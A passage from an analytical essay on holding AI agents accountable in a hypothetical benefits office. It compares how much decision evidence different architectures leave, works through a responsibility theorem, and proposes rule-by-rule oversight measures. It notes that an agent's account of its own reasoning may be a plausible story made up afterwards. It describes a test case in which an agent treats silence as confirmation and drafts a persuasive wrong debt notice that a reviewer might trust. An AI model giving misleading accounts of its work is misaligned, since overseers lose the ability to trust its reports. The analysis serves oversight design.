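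Kroll compares the use of automated systems to medicine. Doctors cannot foresee every result of a treatment, but they must still meet a standard of care. An organisation that deploys a system without finding out whether it works commits what Kroll calls malpractice, and should not be able to excuse itself by calling the system mysterious.

This is a strong reply to an organisation that claims nobody could have known what its agent would do. It also helps with the portability trap, because moving a system requires a new judgement of fitness. Someone in Illinois had to decide that a tool from Florida would work there, and good results in Florida were not enough to justify it. If the director of the benefits office replaces the scoring model with an agent, the regulator can ask for the director's reasons on the first day.

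The reasons may be poor. For example, the director might say only that another office liked the agent. Kroll accepts that these judgements are sometimes informal, that outsiders often cannot get the design records, and that authorities may fail to act on the information they have. The argument shows that there is someone to question, but it does not provide a forum that can make that person answer.

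Kroll also says that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, so failing to do this is a design choice. This is convincing for software that the office runs itself, because it can store the random numbers along with everything else. It is harder to apply when the agent depends on a language model on a supplier's computers, which the supplier can change or withdraw. Kroll could fairly answer that the office chose this supplier, but a record that nobody kept still can't be recovered, so an assessor should ask about reproducibility before the office signs the contract.

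### Four architectures compared

Solozobov (2026) compares how much evidence different architectures produce. The comparison is based on which of the six groups of properties in the Decision Event Schema each architecture fills by construction, meaning without extra logging or other added tools.

| Evidence about the decision | Fixed rules | Trained model plus rules | Trained model with human review | AI agents |
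|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system knew | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| How it reached the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| Where the line between outcomes lies | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| How far to trust the result | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hidden |
| Whether anyone stepped in, and on what authority | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| When it happened, in a protected order | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
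| Properties filled | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

"Partly" means that the organisation can obtain the evidence only by adding something, such as more detailed logs. "Hidden" means that the evidence exists inside the system but nothing exposes it. "No" means that no added tool could recover it.

More automation can leave more evidence. A model combined with written rules scores higher than a model whose results a person reviews, because written rules leave a trace. An auditor can read the benefits office's cutoff of 0.75, whereas a reviewer may cancel a notice without giving a reason. The office currently combines a model with written rules, so replacing that system with agents could reduce its score from three to zero.

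Solozobov based these scores on his own analysis of how each architecture works and did not collect field data, so someone else might rate several entries differently. If each "partly" counts as half, the totals become 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 1. The order stays the same, but trained models with human review score much closer to the combined systems.

The column for AI agents also covers only groups of agents that delegate tasks to one another and use language models with some randomness. A single agent with a short, fixed list of tools might score higher. The score describes what a system produces before anyone adds to it, so an office might still be able to keep useful records for a system that scores zero.

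Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, the limits that applied and the tasks it passed on, with shared reference numbers linking these records. This would bring four of the six properties to "partly", though the proposal is untested and depends on every supplier agreeing to provide the records. An agent's own account of its reasons may also be a plausible story produced afterwards. A log in which separate software recorded blocking a payment is much better evidence than the agent's statement that it checked the limit.

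### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Solozobov's comparison concerns evidence. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) present a theorem about responsibility, which they treat as a quantity to be divided among the people and AI agents who took part in a decision. They require any acceptable division to satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: a participant gets a share only if its actions affected the outcome.
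2. Foreseeability Bound: a participant's share cannot exceed the probability with which it could predict the outcome.
3. Non-Vacuity: at least one share reaches a fixed minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to matter.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

Under the theorem, no division can satisfy all four once the AI agents are independent enough, provided that the participants include a feedback cycle. A feedback cycle is a loop of influence containing at least one person and one AI agent. Suppose the benefits office's evidence agent passes its findings to a notice agent, which drafts a notice for a reviewer. The three form a loop if the evidence agent adjusts its later searches to the reviewer's corrections. Without any feedback from the reviewer, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however independent the agents are.

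|C_min| is the number of participants in the smallest such loop. It counts people and AI agents together, so here it is three.

The paper measures an agent's independence by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve, and the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Suppose the notice agent has values of 0.875 and 0.8, and the evidence agent has 0.9 for both. Their independence is then 0.70 and 0.81, and the theorem uses the lower result, 0.70.

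The paper argues that nobody in the loop can then predict certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 0.30 (1 − 0.70). By the second axiom, each of the three participants can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 90%. The first axiom excludes everyone else, because the theorem concerns outcomes that only members of the loop affect. But the fourth axiom requires the shares to total 100%, which leaves at least 10% that nobody can bear.

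The same calculation gives the general threshold. If the independence figure is A, the participants can together bear at most |C_min| × (1 − A). This total can reach 1 only if A is at most 1 − 1/|C_min|, a threshold Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. The threshold is about 0.667 for three participants, just below the office's 0.70. It is 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten, so a loop with fewer participants reaches its limit at a lower level of independence. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 computer-generated systems, which shows that their program agrees with their mathematics, but they have not measured these quantities in a working organisation.

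The second axiom is far too strict. Suppose three officials make a decision without any AI, and each correctly believes the chance of a serious error is 1 in 1,000. If the error happens, each can bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility, which leaves 99.7% unassigned. Yet hospitals and airlines routinely have to answer for rare accidents. The paper avoids this result for systems below the threshold by assuming the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1.

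Few outcomes probably depend only on members of a loop. The director of the benefits office chose to use the agents and can change their instructions or switch them off. The director is outside the loop but affects which notices go out.

### Liability for the whole outcome

Even if one accepts its assumptions, the theorem covers only accountability that a forum divides among individual participants, and the law has other ways to assign accountability.

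Under joint and several liability, each party can be liable for an entire loss. If a supplier and a debt collector together cause someone to lose $900, a court can let that person recover the full $900 from either one. The two companies can argue afterwards about how to split the cost. Because each is liable for 100%, their shares don't have to add up to 100%, and the fourth axiom does not apply.

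Liability can also rest on the organisation. A tribunal can order the benefits office to cancel a false debt even if none of its staff or agents could have predicted the error. This means rejecting the second axiom, because the office's duty to correct the error doesn't depend on foresight. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply Kiener's argument about answering without fault to anyone who sends an agent to act, since that person could have taken precautions.

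*The Accountability Horizon* accepts much of this. It cites joint and several liability as a precedent for sharing accountability, and suggests that responsibility could be fully allocated if it were assigned to groups. It also says the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole needs to have caused the outcome. The theorem therefore does not show that independent agents are ungovernable.

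It matters more to an office that wants to discipline individuals in proportion to their part in an error. Such an office would have to break the loop or make its agents less independent. If closer supervision reduced the notice agent's first number from 0.875 to 0.8, its independence would fall to 0.64. Each of the three participants could then bear up to 36%, for a total of more than 100%. According to the paper, an audit or an oversight board would not help unless it reduced the agents' independence.

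### A procedure for moving a rule

The portability trap gives an assessor good reason not to apply an old rule to a new system unchanged. Discarding every old rule would be just as careless, since many of them exist because something went wrong. The assessor can instead take the rules one at a time:

1. State the purpose of the rule, in terms of the harm it is meant to prevent or repair.
2. List what the rule assumes about the system and the people around it.
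3. Test each assumption on the new system, using cases where the right answer is known.
4. Keep the rule if its assumptions hold. If one fails, replace the rule with another that serves the same purpose, or change the system so that the assumption holds again.

Suppose the benefits office gives an AI agent the job of contacting employers, gathering evidence and issuing notices. The scoring model still selects the cases. The agent then decides whom to ask and for what, and sends a notice when it judges that it has enough evidence. Before the agent deals with real claimants, the office runs it on 200 old cases in a copy of its computer system, with testers playing the claimants and employers. The results might lead to these changes:

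| Old rule | Purpose | Failed assumption | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approves each notice | Prevent harm from wrong notices | Nothing important happens before the notice | The agent asks the claimant for a payslip first, and a reviewer approves any contact with an employer as well as the notice |
| The policy manager answers for the cutoff | Ensure that someone can explain and change the standard of evidence | A person chose the standard | The office answers for every notice, and a named official approves the agent's written limits |
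| An auditor replays the decision | Show that the notice followed from the evidence | The same version always gives the same result | The office saves all the evidence, and a fixed program calculates the debt from it |
| The office stops notices within two working days of an order | Limit the harm after someone finds a fault | Notices go out slowly | Separate software releases no more than 32 notices a day |
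| Reviewers look for unfair treatment in individual files | Protect groups such as seasonal workers | Unfairness is visible in a single file | The office compares the agent's treatment of different groups every week |

### What the tests might find

In one test case, a claimant earned $1,200 but the employer reported $2,100. The agent emails the employer, gets no answer for two days, treats the payroll figure as confirmed and drafts a clear, persuasive notice for $900. A reviewer who opens the file sees that the agent contacted the employer and may assume that the employer confirmed the wage. Having even a careful reviewer approve the finished notice is therefore a weak safeguard, because the agent made the crucial mistake earlier, when it treated the lack of a reply as confirmation.

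Robodebt's officers did something similar when they treated an averaged income as accurate because they could not reach the person, but the department had told them to. At the benefits office, neither the director nor the supplier could tell the regulator who decided that an unanswered email counts as confirmation. The office must still answer for the notice, and it needs an official who can change the standard.

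Baum and colleagues recommend that this official specify in advance the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should take into account, and the triggers for handing a case to a person. For the benefits office, the purpose might be to establish what each person earned, rather than to recover as much money as possible. The agent might be allowed to contact only the claimant and employers named in the file. It should consider that seasonal earnings vary, and hand over any case in which two wage figures conflict or an employer does not reply.

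The official then inspects what the agent did and revises these instructions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the official may leave something out, the software may express an instruction badly, the agent may not follow it, or the inspection may miss the problem. Their account is philosophical, and they did not test it on a working agent. The office should therefore use separate software to enforce the most important limits, such as the ban on emailing an employer without a reviewer's approval.

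For the third rule, the office runs the 200 cases a second time with the same version of the agent. If 12 of them end differently, that is 6%, or about 480 of the 8,000 notices the office sends in a year. An auditor can then no longer treat a different result on replay as a sign that the record is incomplete or altered.

The office can still have an ordinary program calculate the debt from the wage figures in the payslips and letters the agent gathers. An auditor can then repeat that last step exactly. This restores some of the evidence that written rules produce in Solozobov's comparison, but it cannot show that the agent looked in the right places. The office should therefore also save the agent's searches and messages, including unanswered requests.

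The fourth rule fails because the agent sends notices too quickly. At 32 notices a day, the office sends 64 in two working days, of which about 16 are wrong if the error rate stays at a quarter. An agent that sends 100 an hour around the clock could issue the year's 8,000 notices in 80 hours. In the first 48 hours after an order to stop, it could send 4,800, about 1,200 of them wrong. The office could write a stricter deadline, but it is simpler to have separate software release at most 32 notices a day, so that the two-day rule works as well as it did before.

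The unfair treatment in the fifth row resembles the case of the students who could not get a meeting. Because seasonal workers' earnings vary, the agent might ask them for eight payslips and other people for one. Each request is sensible, and a reviewer who reads the file may consider it thorough. But if many seasonal workers cannot find all eight payslips in time, they are more likely to lose their cases. The office can detect this by comparing how many documents the agent requests from each group and how many people in each group miss the deadline.

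Other rules need no change. Claimants should still see both wage figures in the letter, be able to appeal to a tribunal, and get their money back if the notice was wrong. These rules concern what happens to the claimant, so they depend little on how the software works. A rule that names a particular step, such as approving a letter, is more likely to fail when the system changes.

The procedure's obvious weakness is that people can list only the assumptions they notice. The office might test how the agent handles employers who do not reply but never consider one that sends a forged payslip. The office should therefore start with a small number of real cases, hold every notice until a reviewer has independently checked the evidence, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. If it cannot find a workable rule for one of the agent's tasks, it should leave that task to staff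 or the old software. For example, the agent could still collect payslips without being able to send demands for money.
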